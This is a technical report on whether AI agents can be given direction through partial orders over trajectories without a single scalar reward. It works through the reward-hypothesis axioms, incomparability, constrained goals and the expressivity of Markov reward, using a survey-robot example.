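# Giving an AI agent a direction without a single scalar objective

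## Trajectories, rewards and orderings

An artificial agent is a program that repeatedly takes in observations and chooses actions. Examples include a warehouse robot and a language model that runs web searches to answer a question. Designers have to specify what the agent's actions are for, and in most of the theory they do this with a single number, called a scalar. The better course of action is the one with the higher expected score. This report examines whether designers could instead use a weaker relation called a partial order, which marks some courses of action as worse than others without placing all of them on one scale. Mathematicians and economists have long studied partial orders, but their use for steering AI agents is much less settled, partly because "goal", "direction" and "reduce" each have several meanings.

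### What an agent does

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives definitions general enough for most agents. It starts from finite sets of possible observations and actions. At each step the agent receives an observation $o$ and takes an action $a$, so a run produces a sequence $o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \ldots$. The paper calls this sequence a history, while other writers call it a trajectory. The sequence produced so far by a run still under way is a partial history.

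A policy is the agent's rule for acting. It takes the history so far and the latest observation, and it returns an action or a probability for each action. The environment works the same way from the other side: given the history, it produces the next observation with some probability. Multiplying these probabilities step by step gives the chance of any particular history,

$$\Pr(o_1,a_1,\ldots,o_n,a_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} e(o_i \mid \text{history so far})\;\pi(a_i \mid \text{history so far}, o_i),$$

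where $e$ stands for the environment and $\pi$ for the policy. In a given environment, then, choosing a policy amounts to choosing a probability distribution over trajectories. A designer who can compare such distributions can compare policies.

A trajectory can be a sequence of steps that involves no physical movement. *ArenaRL* (2026), on training language-model agents for open-ended tasks, describes one as repeated rounds of reasoning, a tool call and the tool's feedback, followed by a final answer.

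*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting, has a standard model of the environment but none of the agent. The standard environment model is the Markov decision process, in which the current state carries all the past information relevant to the next state and reward. Researchers have not reached a similar agreement on what an agent is or what form its purpose must take, which leaves open whether it needs a single scalar objective.

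### Reward and return

Reward is a number attached to each step of a trajectory. To judge the whole trajectory one adds the rewards up, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots$$

The total $G$ is the discounted return. For the rewards 2, −1, 0 and 4, a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ gives a return of 2 − 0.9 + 0 + 2.916, or about 4.02. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the return is exactly 2, because the final 4 contributes only 0.5, which cancels the −0.5 from the second reward. An agent with this kind of scalar objective should follow the policy with the highest expected return.

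Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, use the same sequence of rewards to ask what the numbers mean. They argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself and gets its meaning from the preferences over policies that it helps to express. Doubling every reward doubles every return but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The ranking is therefore the thing to study, and the rewards are one way to write it down.

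The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal that the agent receives. Bowling and colleagues work out which conditions, or axioms, a set of preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold. One of them is completeness, which requires every pair of options to have a ranking, ties included. Abel and colleagues conclude that no reward function can encode the view of a person who thinks that happiness and justice cannot be ranked against each other. There are also examples outside ethics.

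### Five routes for a survey robot

Suppose a robot with a limited battery surveys a site. Its designer cares about how many areas the robot maps and how many samples it identifies, but has no exchange rate between the two. The robot can take one of five routes.

| Route | Areas mapped | Samples identified | Routes that are better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | A+ |
| B | 1 | 4 | none |
| C | 2 | 2 | none |
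| D | 1 | 1 | A, B, C, A+ |
| A+ | 5 | 1 | none |

The designer adopts one rule, which economists call Pareto dominance. A route is at least as good as another if it is no worse on either count, and it is better if it also does better on at least one. The rule ranks five of the ten pairs of routes. D is worse than each of the other four routes, and A is worse than A+. The rule leaves the other five pairs unranked: A and B, A and C, B and C, A+ and B, and A+ and C.

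A relation of this kind is a preorder. Everything is at least as good as itself, and the relation is transitive, so if A+ is at least as good as A, and A is at least as good as D, then A+ is at least as good as D. A partial order, strictly defined, also requires that no two different things are each at least as good as the other. Routes can break that condition, since two different paths might both score (4, 1). "Partial order" is also used loosely for any preorder that leaves some pairs unranked, and that usage causes no problems here.

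Those two paths with the score (4, 1) would be tied, and a designer would be indifferent between them. A and B are incomparable, because neither is at least as good as the other. Bowling and colleagues make the same distinction between a person who would be equally satisfied with an apple or a banana and a person who has no preference at all, and so has made no judgement about the pair. The two people may look alike from outside, because either might pick either fruit, but they respond differently to a small improvement in one of the options.

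For the robot the test runs as follows.

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other. A wins on areas by 4 to 1, and B wins on samples by 4 to 1.
2. A+ is better than A, with one more area and the same single sample.
3. A+ is not better than B, because it still has one sample against B's four.
4. So A and B are not tied. If they were, anything better than A would also be better than B.

Philosophers call this pattern the small-improvement argument. According to *Incommensurable Values* by Andersson and Hsieh (2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a version for preferences dates from the 1950s, when R. Duncan Luce published one and credited it to Howard Raiffa. In the best-known case, from Joseph Raz, a person could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. A slightly better legal career still does not seem better than the musical one,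 so the original two careers were not equally good.

Not everyone accepts the argument. The careers may in fact be comparable, and people may simply lack the knowledge to compare them. Or the comparison may be vague: Gustafsson (2013) holds that the argument fails because some of the comparisons in it might be indeterminate, neither true nor false. The philosopher Ruth Chang accepts that the careers are neither better, worse nor equal, but thinks they may stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par", and so remain comparable after all. (The encyclopedia entry accordingly says "incommensurable" where the survey robot's routes are here "incomparable", and keeps the latter word for cases with no positive relation of any kind.)

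These objections don't apply to the robot's routes, because the rule settles every comparison by arithmetic, leaving nothing vague or hidden. They do apply to the earlier decision to adopt the rule. A designer might have left A and B unranked only because nobody had yet worked out how many areas a sample is worth. The economist Amartya Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, calls such a gap tentative, and contrasts it with an assertive gap, which remains when the reasoning is finished. His example of an assertive gap is a man who can prevent either the destruction of the ancient city of Nineveh or the murder of a thousand people, and who concludes after full reflection that he can rank neither above the other. The same man can easily rank the loss of Nineveh against the loss of all Syria. The two kinds of gap look identical in a written ordering, but only a tentative one is left open for further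 reasoning to fill.

A and B are hard to rank because each is better than the other in some respect. Sen argues that the lack of a common unit does not in general make choices hard, since a person who loves bananas and hates apples chooses easily without one. Likewise, the robot's designer can rank A above D without knowing what a sample is worth.

No single number per route can reproduce the designer's relation. Suppose each route had a number, and one route was at least as good as another exactly when its number was at least as high. Of any two numbers, one is at least as high as the other, so either A would be at least as good as B or B would be at least as good as A. Neither is true in the designer's relation. Single numbers still fail if equal numbers mean only "neither is better", so that ties and incomparable pairs look the same. A and B would need equal numbers, and so would A+ and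 B. Then A+ and A would have equal numbers, although A+ is better than A.

Incomparability also gives "best" two possible meanings. An option is undominated if no available option is better than it, and optimal if it is at least as good as every available option. Sen calls undominated options "maximal". When the options are A, B, C and D, the first three are undominated, but none of them is optimal. If A+ is added, A becomes dominated, and the undominated options are A+, B and C. Every optimal option is undominated, and under a complete preorder every undominated option is also optimal, so theories built on a single number don't need to distinguish the two.

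### What would count as a directional structure

The robot's rule gives it some direction, since a designer can object to D without ranking A against B. A relation like this can be called a "directional structure", but the phrase has no accepted formal definition, and recent papers on reinforcement learning use "directional" for something else. *Geometric Distributional Control* (2026) describes a vehicle at an intersection whose camera shows that left, right and straight ahead are all passable, but not which of them leads to the goal. The method supplies the direction by giving more weight to stretches of path that tend to make progress towards that goal. *StructRL* (2026) uses a "directional signal" that favours moves which shorten a computed distance $d$. A move from state $s$ to state $s'$ gets the weight $\exp(\lambda(d(s)-d(s')))$, so with $\lambda = 1$ a move that cuts the distance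 by one unit gets about 2.7 times the weight of a move that leaves it unchanged. In both papers, direction means the way towards something that a goal or a number has already picked out, whereas a directional structure in the sense used here would have to work without either.

A candidate has to pass three tests.

1. It guides: in at least some situations it excludes a course of action that the agent could have taken.
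2. It is open: it names no final state to reach, and it leaves some pairs of options unranked.
3. It is not reducible to a scalar objective.

Guidance is the easiest requirement to satisfy, but some preorders fail it. For example, a relation in which each route is at least as good as itself, but not as any other route, is a preorder that excludes nothing. The robot's rule satisfies the requirement because it excludes D whenever A, B or C is available.

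According to Abel and colleagues, learning is usually seen as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop, as when a program has learned to play backgammon or Go optimally. They would rather treat learning as continual adaptation, with no such endpoint. A relation that passes the openness test has no built-in endpoint, but whether it passes depends partly on what the agent can do. The designer's rule passes when the robot's battery is too small for it to map every area and identify every sample in one trip. If the battery is large enough, a trip that does all of this is at least as good as every other, so the rule has an optimal route on that site and behaves much like an ordinary goal.

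A goal can also pass one half of the openness test and fail the other. Abel and Ho discuss stating a goal by sorting policies into an acceptable set and an unacceptable one. Such a goal need not mention any final state, and it may allow very varied behaviour. It still ranks every pair of policies, since policies in the same set are tied and every acceptable policy ranks above every unacceptable one. Scoring acceptable policies 1 and the rest 0 reproduces this ranking exactly. Varied behaviour is therefore poor evidence that some policies are incomparable, because a large set of tied policies allows it too.

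### Three senses of "reduce"

Saying that a partial order "reduces to" a scalar may mean any of three things, and in the robot example, the answer is different for each.

The strictest is exact reduction, which gives each option a number so that one option's number is at least as high as another's exactly when the relation ranks it at least as high. The proof above rules this out for the five routes, and would do so for any relation with an incomparable pair. Such a relation can still be represented by several functions together. In a multi-utility representation, one option is at least as good as another exactly when every function in a set scores it at least as high. *A topological study for the existence of lower-semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utilities* (2024) cites a proof that every preorder has such a representation. For the robot, the count of areas and the count of samples already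 form the set.

A weaker claim is that some number respects every ranking in the relation while also ranking the pairs that the relation leaves open. Call this completion. Its standard form is the Richter–Peleg utility, which appears in *Characterization of the existence of semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations* (2020): an option at least as good as another never gets a lower number, and a strictly better option always gets a higher one. For any finite list of options such a number exists, and one can build it by counting, for each option, how many options on the list it is at least as good as, itself included. That gives D a score of 1, A, B and C a score of 2, and A+ a score of 3. (On some infinite sets no Richter–Peleg utility exists, so completion is not guaranteed everywhere.)

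There are many ways to complete the designer's ordering, and they disagree. Adding areas and samples gives A+ 6, A and B 5 each, C 4 and D 2. Counting each sample as four areas gives B 17, C 10, A+ 9, A 8 and D 5. Both scores keep all five of the designer's rankings, but the plain sum puts A above C and the weighted one puts C above A, a pair the designer had left unranked. In general, a scalarisation, a formula that turns several criteria into one number, settles comparisons that the designer left open. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes David Silver and colleagues as holding that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and then disputes their preference for scalar methods. The quoted claim is correct for the robot's routes, but a weighted combination doesn't exactly reproduce the designer's partial ordering. Either score is acceptable to someone who only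 needs the robot to avoid D, but someone who left A and C unranked on purpose has reason to reject both.

The weakest claim is only that a scalar was used in training. This is true even of *ArenaRL*, which compares trajectories in pairs because scoring each one alone has limitations. It then turns the comparisons into scores and trains the model to maximise expected reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Methods that reward an agent for novelty also use a scalar in this way. But maximising that scalar need not be the agent's purpose. Bowling and colleagues treat separately the case in which a designer holds the preferences and the agent only receives a signal. Quite different signals can also support the same behaviour. In Abel and Ho's example, a runner training for a marathon adds a reward for beating yesterday's time. This leaves the best course of action unchanged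 only if the runner also loses reward for getting slower. Otherwise the best plan is to alternate between slowing down and speeding up, collecting the bonus with each improvement.

So using a scalar in the training code doesn't settle whether any scalar describes what the trained agent does. An agent trained on the plain sum of areas and samples may well end up ranking routes by that sum, but it may not.

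### What a fixed goal is

An agent with a directional structure contrasts with one that has a fixed goal. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes that reinforcement learning uses "goal" both for maximising return and for concrete accomplishments such as getting to the refrigerator. Either counts as a fixed goal here if it supplies a complete and unchanging ranking of outcomes that the agent's choices serve. Reaching the refrigerator supplies a crude ranking, in which all outcomes where the agent gets there are tied and rank above all outcomes where it does not. A fixed goal can include any number of ties, but every pair of outcomes must be comparable.

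Behaviour alone may not reveal whether an agent has such a goal. The essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play noughts and crosses identically. One searches for the best move under the rules, and the other looks its moves up in a giant table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, but the program using the table plays badly. On this view, attributing a goal to an agent means predicting what it will do in situations it has not faced before.

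Suppose the survey robot can take a new route E, with a score of (3, 3), as well as A, B, C and D. If the robot has the fixed goal of maximising areas plus samples, we can predict that it will take E, which scores 6, while the next-best routes score 5. If it has only the designer's rule, we can predict that it will avoid C and D, but not which of A, B and E it will take.

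## When an ordering reduces to a scalar reward

The survey robot's rule has no exact scalar equivalent because it leaves some pairs of routes unranked. That proof dealt with a short list of routes, but a working agent usually chooses between policies, each of which can produce several histories with different probabilities. An ordering can then rank every pair of policies and still match no reward. Bowling and colleagues give the full list of conditions an ordering must meet to match one. Four of their five axioms come from the theory of choice under risk that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (vNM) developed in the 1940s, and the fifth is their own.

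### Scoring whole histories

The account starts from a preference relation on probability distributions over finite histories. $X \succsim Y$ means that distribution $X$ is at least as good as distribution $Y$, and $X \sim Y$ means that they are tied. The mixture $pX+(1-p)Z$ draws a history from $X$ with probability $p$ and from $Z$ otherwise. The vNM axioms are as follows.

1. Completeness: for any $X$ and $Y$, either $X \succsim Y$ or $Y \succsim X$, or both.
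2. Transitivity: if $X \succsim Y$ and $Y \succsim Z$, then $X \succsim Z$.
3. Independence: $X \succsim Y$ exactly when $pX+(1-p)Z \succsim pY+(1-p)Z$, for every $Z$ and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.
4. Continuity: if $X \succsim Y \succsim Z$, then for some $p$ the mixture $pX+(1-p)Z$ is tied with $Y$.

Bowling and colleagues explain independence with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. Both give chocolate on tails. On heads, one gives an apple and the other a banana. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the apple coin, whatever the chance of heads, because the coins differ only on heads. For continuity, suppose someone likes apples best, bananas second and chocolate least. Some chance of heads should make a coin that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails exactly as good to them as a banana for certain.

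By the vNM theorem, a relation satisfies these four axioms exactly when there is a utility function $u$ on histories such that $X \succsim Y$ if and only if the expected value of $u$ under $X$ is at least its expected value under $Y$. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit.

So the four axioms already give a scalar objective, and turning it into a reward takes one more step. Call an observation together with the action that follows it a transition. When transition $t$ follows history $h$, pay the agent the change in utility, $r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$. Over three steps the payments add up to

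$$[u(t_1)-u(\varepsilon)]+[u(t_1t_2)-u(t_1)]+[u(t_1t_2t_3)-u(t_1t_2)] = u(t_1t_2t_3)-u(\varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the empty history. Everything in the middle cancels, and the total is the utility of the whole history minus a constant. Read this way, the reward hypothesis follows from the vNM axioms alone. The catch is that each payment may depend on everything that has happened so far, and Bowling and colleagues warn that a bounded agent, or a bounded observer, may be unable to compute it.

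### Making the reward depend on the latest step

Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's most recent experience. Some sensible utilities can't be broken down into such rewards. For example, suppose a robot's trip has two legs, and on each leg it either maps (m) or takes samples (s). The designer wants variety, so she ranks ms above mm and sm above ss, and leaves all other pairs unranked. Scoring the varied trips 1 and the others 0 respects both rankings. No Markov reward can do so if the robot's state doesn't record the first leg. When a trip's score is the first leg's reward plus a positive discount times the second leg's, ms beats mm only if sampling has a higher reward than mapping on the second leg, and sm beats ss only if the reverse is true.

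Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases with an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. Write $t\cdot X$ for the distribution $X$ with the transition $t$ placed in front of every history. The axiom says that each transition has a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all $X$ and $Y$,

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot X)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}Y \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot Y)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}X.$$

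The formula is awkward because it expresses a claim about amounts using only preferences between coin tosses. In terms of utility it becomes much simpler. Multiply both sides by $1+\gamma(t)$ and rearrange:

$$u(t\cdot X)-u(t\cdot Y)=\gamma(t)\,[u(X)-u(Y)].$$

Placing the same transition before two futures may weaken the preference between them but never reverses it. The designer who wants variety violates this condition, because she prefers sampling after mapping and mapping after sampling.

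The reward now follows in one line. Since the zero point of $u$ is arbitrary, set $u(\varepsilon)=0$, take $Y$ to be the empty history and $X$ to be any history $h$, and write $r(t)$ for $u(t)$. This gives the recursion in the paper's main theorem. A relation satisfies all five axioms exactly when there are a reward $r$, a discount $\gamma$ and a utility $u$ whose expected value represents the relation, with

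$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

The discount can differ from one transition to the next. With rewards of 2, −1 and 4, and discounts of 0.9 and 0.5 on the first two transitions, the history has a value of 2 + (0.9 × −1) + (0.9 × 0.5 × 4), or 2.9. A discount of 1 throughout makes the value the sum of the rewards, and a discount of 0 excludes all rewards after that step, as at the end of a game. The preferences determine which of these forms the objective takes.

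Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had earlier proposed a simpler axiom called Memoryless, under which $X \succsim Y$ exactly when $t\cdot X \succsim t\cdot Y$. Putting $t$ before both $X$ and $Y$ therefore can't change which is preferred, but it can change how strongly. Bowling and colleagues show that this axiom corresponds to allowing discounts above 1.

All of this concerns finite histories, but a policy can run for ever. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, the history it has produced so far is always at least as good. This rule can itself leave some policies unranked, even with a Markov reward. Suppose the discount is 1, one policy earns 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and another earns 1 and then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. Their running totals are 2, 2, 4, 4, … and 1, 3, 3, 5, …, so the policy with the higher total changes at every step, and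 neither counts as at least as good as the other. These gaps come from the method of comparing endless runs, not from the designer's values. A constant discount of 0.9 would rank the first policy higher.

### Incomparable values and circular preferences

Chang's work on incomparable values supplies the main objection to completeness. She argues that a comparison has to be in some respect: a stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but it can't simply be greater. In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues apply this to experiences, and ask what common currency would measure a walk on the beach against breakfast. Bowling and colleagues mention that the economist Robert Aumann worked out a version of the theory without completeness in 1962. (The replacement for the single utility is a set of utilities.)

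The best reply uses Chang's own point that the stick and the ball become comparable once someone specifies the respect in which to compare them. A designer who can't rank two outcomes may only have failed to say what the comparison is for. This reply is persuasive for the gaps that Sen calls tentative, but less so for assertive gaps, which remain even after the designer has said what the comparison is for. The agent must still act, but taking one option doesn't make it at least as good as the other.

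Without completeness, continuity can also fail, at least as worded above. If the survey robot's rule compares gambles by their expected number of areas and expected number of samples, it satisfies transitivity, independence and temporal γ-indifference (with a discount of 1). Suppose route E scores (3, 3), a new route F scores (2, 3), and route D scores (1, 1), so E is better than F and F is better than D. A gamble that gives E with probability $p$ and D otherwise yields an expected $1+2p$ areas and the same number of samples. It matches F on areas when $p$ is one half and on samples only when $p$ is 1, so there is no break-even point. For every $p$ between those values, the gamble has more areas but fewer samples than F, and the rule leaves the two unranked.

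Transitivity looks harder to give up. Bowling and colleagues think no coherent goal could contain a cycle, but a cycle can easily arise when a designer combines several coherent judgements. For example, three engineers might rank routes A, B and C differently, one as A, B, C, another as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. By majority vote, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

An agent that acts on this relation can fall into a well-known trap. Starting with A, it will give up a little battery charge to switch to C, a little more to switch from C to B, and more again to switch from B back to A, ending with less charge and nothing gained. Every route also loses to some other route, so none is undominated. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) defines a decision problem that can contain such cycles. It replaces the reward with a "preference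 margin", a number for each pair of state–action combinations that records how strongly one is preferred to the other, and it judges a policy by its average margin against every other policy. If each winning route in the engineers' vote has a margin of 1 over the loser, a policy that picks A, B or C with equal probability has an average margin of exactly 0 against each of them, so nothing beats it. Randomising therefore restores some guidance, but the relation is no longer a preorder, and it leaves no pair unranked because every pair has a margin.

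### Constrained goals, randomness and risk

Engineers often give an agent one quantity to maximise and a limit on another. The formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, which has one reward function to maximise and others that restrict which policies are allowed. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) argues that this is usually the easiest way to specify a problem. Bowling and colleagues credit the post with showing that such problems cannot in general be reduced to ordinary ones with a single reward, which they attribute to the independence and continuity axioms.

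In their example an agent moves twice, choosing L or R each time. The four possible histories have these totals:

| History | Total of $r_1$ | Total of $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The goal is to maximise the expected total of $r_1$ while keeping the expected total of $r_2$ at or above zero. Any gamble within this limit ranks above any gamble outside it. We can test independence by comparing an even toss between RL and RR with a certain LL, then comparing the two again after mixing each half and half with RR.

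| Gamble | Expected $r_1$ | Expected $r_2$ | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ RL, ½ RR | 0.5 | 0 | yes |
| LL | 1 | −1 | no |
| The toss mixed with RR (¼ RL, ¾ RR) | 0.25 | 0.5 | yes |
| LL mixed with RR (½ LL, ½ RR) | 0.5 | 0 | yes |

Before the mixing, the toss is preferred because LL breaks the limit. Afterwards both gambles are within the limit and the one containing LL is preferred, by 0.5 to 0.25, a reversal that violates independence.

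The paper's example for continuity contains a slip. Bowling and colleagues rank the gamble ½ RL, ½ RR above the gamble ½ LR, ½ RR, and rank both above RR, which they call infeasible. But their table gives RR an $r_2$ total of 1, which is within the limit. RR therefore ties with ½ LR, ½ RR, because both have an expected $r_1$ of 0, and the axiom holds with $p=0$. Using LR as the worst option repairs the example. LR has an $r_2$ total of −1, so mixing it with the best gamble gives an expected $r_2$ of $-(1-p)$. This is below zero for every $p$ less than 1, so the mixture ranks below the middle gamble. At $p=1$ the mixture ranks above it, so no value of $p$ makes the two equally good.

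Subtracting a penalty for low $r_2$, which means maximising $r_1+\lambda r_2$, does not give the agent a reason to choose the even toss that the constrained goal calls for, whatever the weight $\lambda$. With a weight below one half, the agent does best with LL or RL and breaks the limit. With a weight above one half, it does best with RR and gets no $r_1$ at all. At exactly one half, LL, RL and RR all score 0.5, and the agent has no reason to choose the toss over them. A scalar reward always has a deterministic policy among its best ones, but here the only deterministic policy within the limit is RR, and the toss does better. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, study a wider class of problems that includes constrained ones. They show that no stationary reward function can express those goals, and solve the problems as a game in which the learning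 algorithm still receives a number at every step, but the reward changes in response to the policy.

Defenders of independence can object that an agent with a constrained goal will not stick to its plans. Suppose it prefers the even toss between LL and RR, and the toss gives LL. If the agent looks only at what lies ahead, LL breaks the limit, so it now wants something else. It keeps to the plan only if it takes account of the RR that could have happened. That may be odd for a person making one decision, but it seems quite reasonable for a company that limits the average accident rate across a fleet of robots, since the other robots' trips really do happen. Whether rationality requires independence seems to depend on what the probabilities stand for.

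The constrained goal is not a directional structure, however. If all gambles outside the limit are tied, it ranks every pair. A single number reproduces this ranking if it equals the expected $r_1$ for gambles within the limit and −1 for the rest, but that number isn't the expected value of any score for individual histories.

Giving an agent a bonus for acting unpredictably, a common way to encourage exploration, conflicts with the independence axiom. The bonus is the entropy of the policy, $-\sum_a \pi_a \log \pi_a$, which is about 0.69 for an even choice between two actions and zero for a definite choice. If two actions are equally good, the agent strictly prefers tossing a coin between them, but independence requires a mixture of two tied options to tie with both. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) avoids the conflict by applying independence only to randomness that comes from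 the environment, so the agent may value its own randomness without breaking the axiom. The underlying preference relation is still complete.

Researchers disagree slightly about which axiom rules out risk-sensitive goals. In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues hold that it is independence, and they cite the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate that axiom. Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses a further 0 or 1, and aims to maximise its average total minus a penalty for variance. They hold that temporal γ-indifference rules out this goal.

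Both diagnoses are correct, for different parts of the problem. If the penalty is 4 times the variance and the first reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, always taking 1 next gives a total of 1 or 2, which scores 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Taking the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, which scores 1. The best policy therefore has to remember the first reward. Once the state includes that memory, a suitable Markov reward will produce this policy. More memory can't fix the rest of the ranking, though, because the ranking violates independence. A certain total of 2 beats a certain total of 1, but if each is mixed with an even chance of a total of 0, the scores become −3 and −0.5, and the order reverses.

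### Partial orders as tasks

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, using only a Markov reward. Alice's task can take one of three forms: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories of some fixed length. The third form can express quite specific preferences, such as reaching the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a subgoal in under twenty.

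A reward expresses a partial ordering, in their sense, if every ranking that Alice lists also holds between the returns. Pairs that she leaves out impose no condition. This is completion, as described in the survey robot's case, and it is much easier to achieve than exact reduction. Even so, they prove that for each form there are tasks and environments in which no Markov reward succeeds. For example, the two rankings given by the designer who wants variety form a partial ordering of two-step trajectories that no Markov reward completes.

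Their own counterexamples use an environment with a left state and a right state, and two actions in each. In one of them, an agent that takes action 2 in the left state never reaches the right state. Alice accepts only the policy that takes action 2 on the left and action 1 on the right. No reward can rank it above the policy that takes action 2 in both states, because the two policies differ only in the right state, which neither reaches. Bowling and colleagues set this case aside because they assume that a preference between policies must reflect a difference in the histories they produce.

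Their second counterexample is harder to dismiss. Alice accepts only the two policies that take different actions in the two states. For both policies to be optimal, both actions must be optimal in each state. Any combination of actions is then optimal, including the same action in both states, which Alice rejects. Her preference has the same form as the preference for variety. Both break temporal γ-indifference because the better action in the right state depends on what the agent did in the left state. Bowling and colleagues report that adding suitable information to the state removes the problem.

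The paper also shows that requiring policies to tie differs from leaving them unranked. Suppose Alice accepts every policy except the one that takes action 2 in both states. If the three acceptable policies must all tie for best, no reward works, because any reward that ties them would again tie the fourth with them. If they only have to beat the fourth, Alice can use a reward that is higher for action 1 than for action 2 in each state. A designer who requires options to be equal may therefore rule out every reward, even when some reward would work if the options were left unranked.

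In any finite environment, an efficient algorithm based on linear programming either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. Abel and colleagues ran it on 200 randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies at each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This suggests that the failures aren't limited to contrived examples, though such small random cases can't establish how often they arise for tasks people care about. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them, so a purpose stated once as a reward can't always be reused.

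### Whether reward is enough

Sutton also co-wrote *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which makes a larger claim. It hypothesises that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. *Scalar reward is not enough*, by Peter Vamplew and colleagues, replies that an intelligent agent needs several rewards kept separate. The two groups also disagree about which approach is more general. Silver and colleagues regard learning with multiple objectives as a special case, and argue that a solution to a general problem also covers its special cases. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with only one entry.

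However many things an agent cares about, one utility is enough to represent its preferences if they satisfy the vNM axioms. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew and colleagues describe an agent with several rewards as maximising some "utility" computed from them, so that agent would also rank everything. They argue more convincingly that an agent that tracks each reward separately can learn about possible future priorities while acting on its present ones, and can switch quickly when they change. An agent that has seen only the sum of the rewards has no such knowledge to use. They concede that learning and imitation, at least, do not strictly require more than one reward.

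They also appeal to biology. Natural selection favours reproduction, but an animal has separate drives such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. Pain requires an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, and they conclude that no single signal could combine the two. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, also oppose scalar reward but reject this argument against it. A fixed formula can combine any number of drives, and if their relative importance varies with circumstances, the state can include those circumstances.

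According to Hamidi and Deacon, the form of a drive resists scalarisation. Bodies have lethal limits, so a drive sets a minimum to satisfy rather than a quantity to maximise. Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a limit set for survival. This is a constrained goal, so it has the consequences shown in the L and R example, and the best policy may be to forage only half the time.

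The argument works for the budget, but lethal limits alone don't support it. An animal dies when its actual temperature goes too high, whatever its average temperature across possible lives. A reward of 1 for staying alive and 0 for dying can represent such a limit, and its expected value is the probability of survival. Only a limit on a probability or an average, such as keeping the risk of death below 2 per cent, conflicts with independence. It is an empirical question whether animals have budgets of that kind or just trade risk against food.

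Hamidi and Deacon argue separately that completeness fails. Grass and grasshoppers occupy different niches, and in their view there is no fact about which is better. They describe survival as a criterion that organisms satisfy without maximising anything, and infer that it can't supply a complete ordering. That doesn't follow, because dividing organisms into viable and unviable gives a complete ordering in which all the viable organisms are tied, just as dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable does. The incomparability therefore has to come from the difference in niches. But that is a relation between species, and they would need a further argument to show that a single animal or artificial agent faces options that are incomparable in the same way.

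In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues advise anyone who writes down a Markov reward to check that each of the five axioms suits their purpose, because using such a reward commits them to all five. They don't want to abandon the reward hypothesis.

### Which axiom each proposal gives up

Abel and Ho list several "goal languages" and say that some, including constrained, risk-sensitive and lexicographic goals, can express more than a Markov reward. They leave open which axioms a general theory of goals should adopt. A more expressive goal language may still rank every pair, because an ordering leaves pairs unranked only if it gives up completeness, and most of the alternatives give up something else. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), for instance, lets preferences depend on the past but requires them to be complete and transitive at every time.

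| Proposal | Axiom it gives up | Does it rank every pair? |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance on several counts, as in the survey robot's rule | Completeness, and with it continuity as worded above | No |
| Niches that cannot be ranked, as described by Hamidi and Deacon | Completeness, on their account | No, on their account |
| Pairwise preference margins | Transitivity, when the margins form a cycle | Yes |
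| A limit on an expected total | Independence and continuity | Yes |
| A penalty for variance | Independence; its best policy may also need memory | Yes |
| A bonus for unpredictable actions | Independence, unless the axiom covers only the environment's randomness | Yes |
| Lexicographic order | Continuity | Yes |
| A reward that depends on the whole history | Temporal γ-indifference | Yes |

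## Partial orders over trajectories

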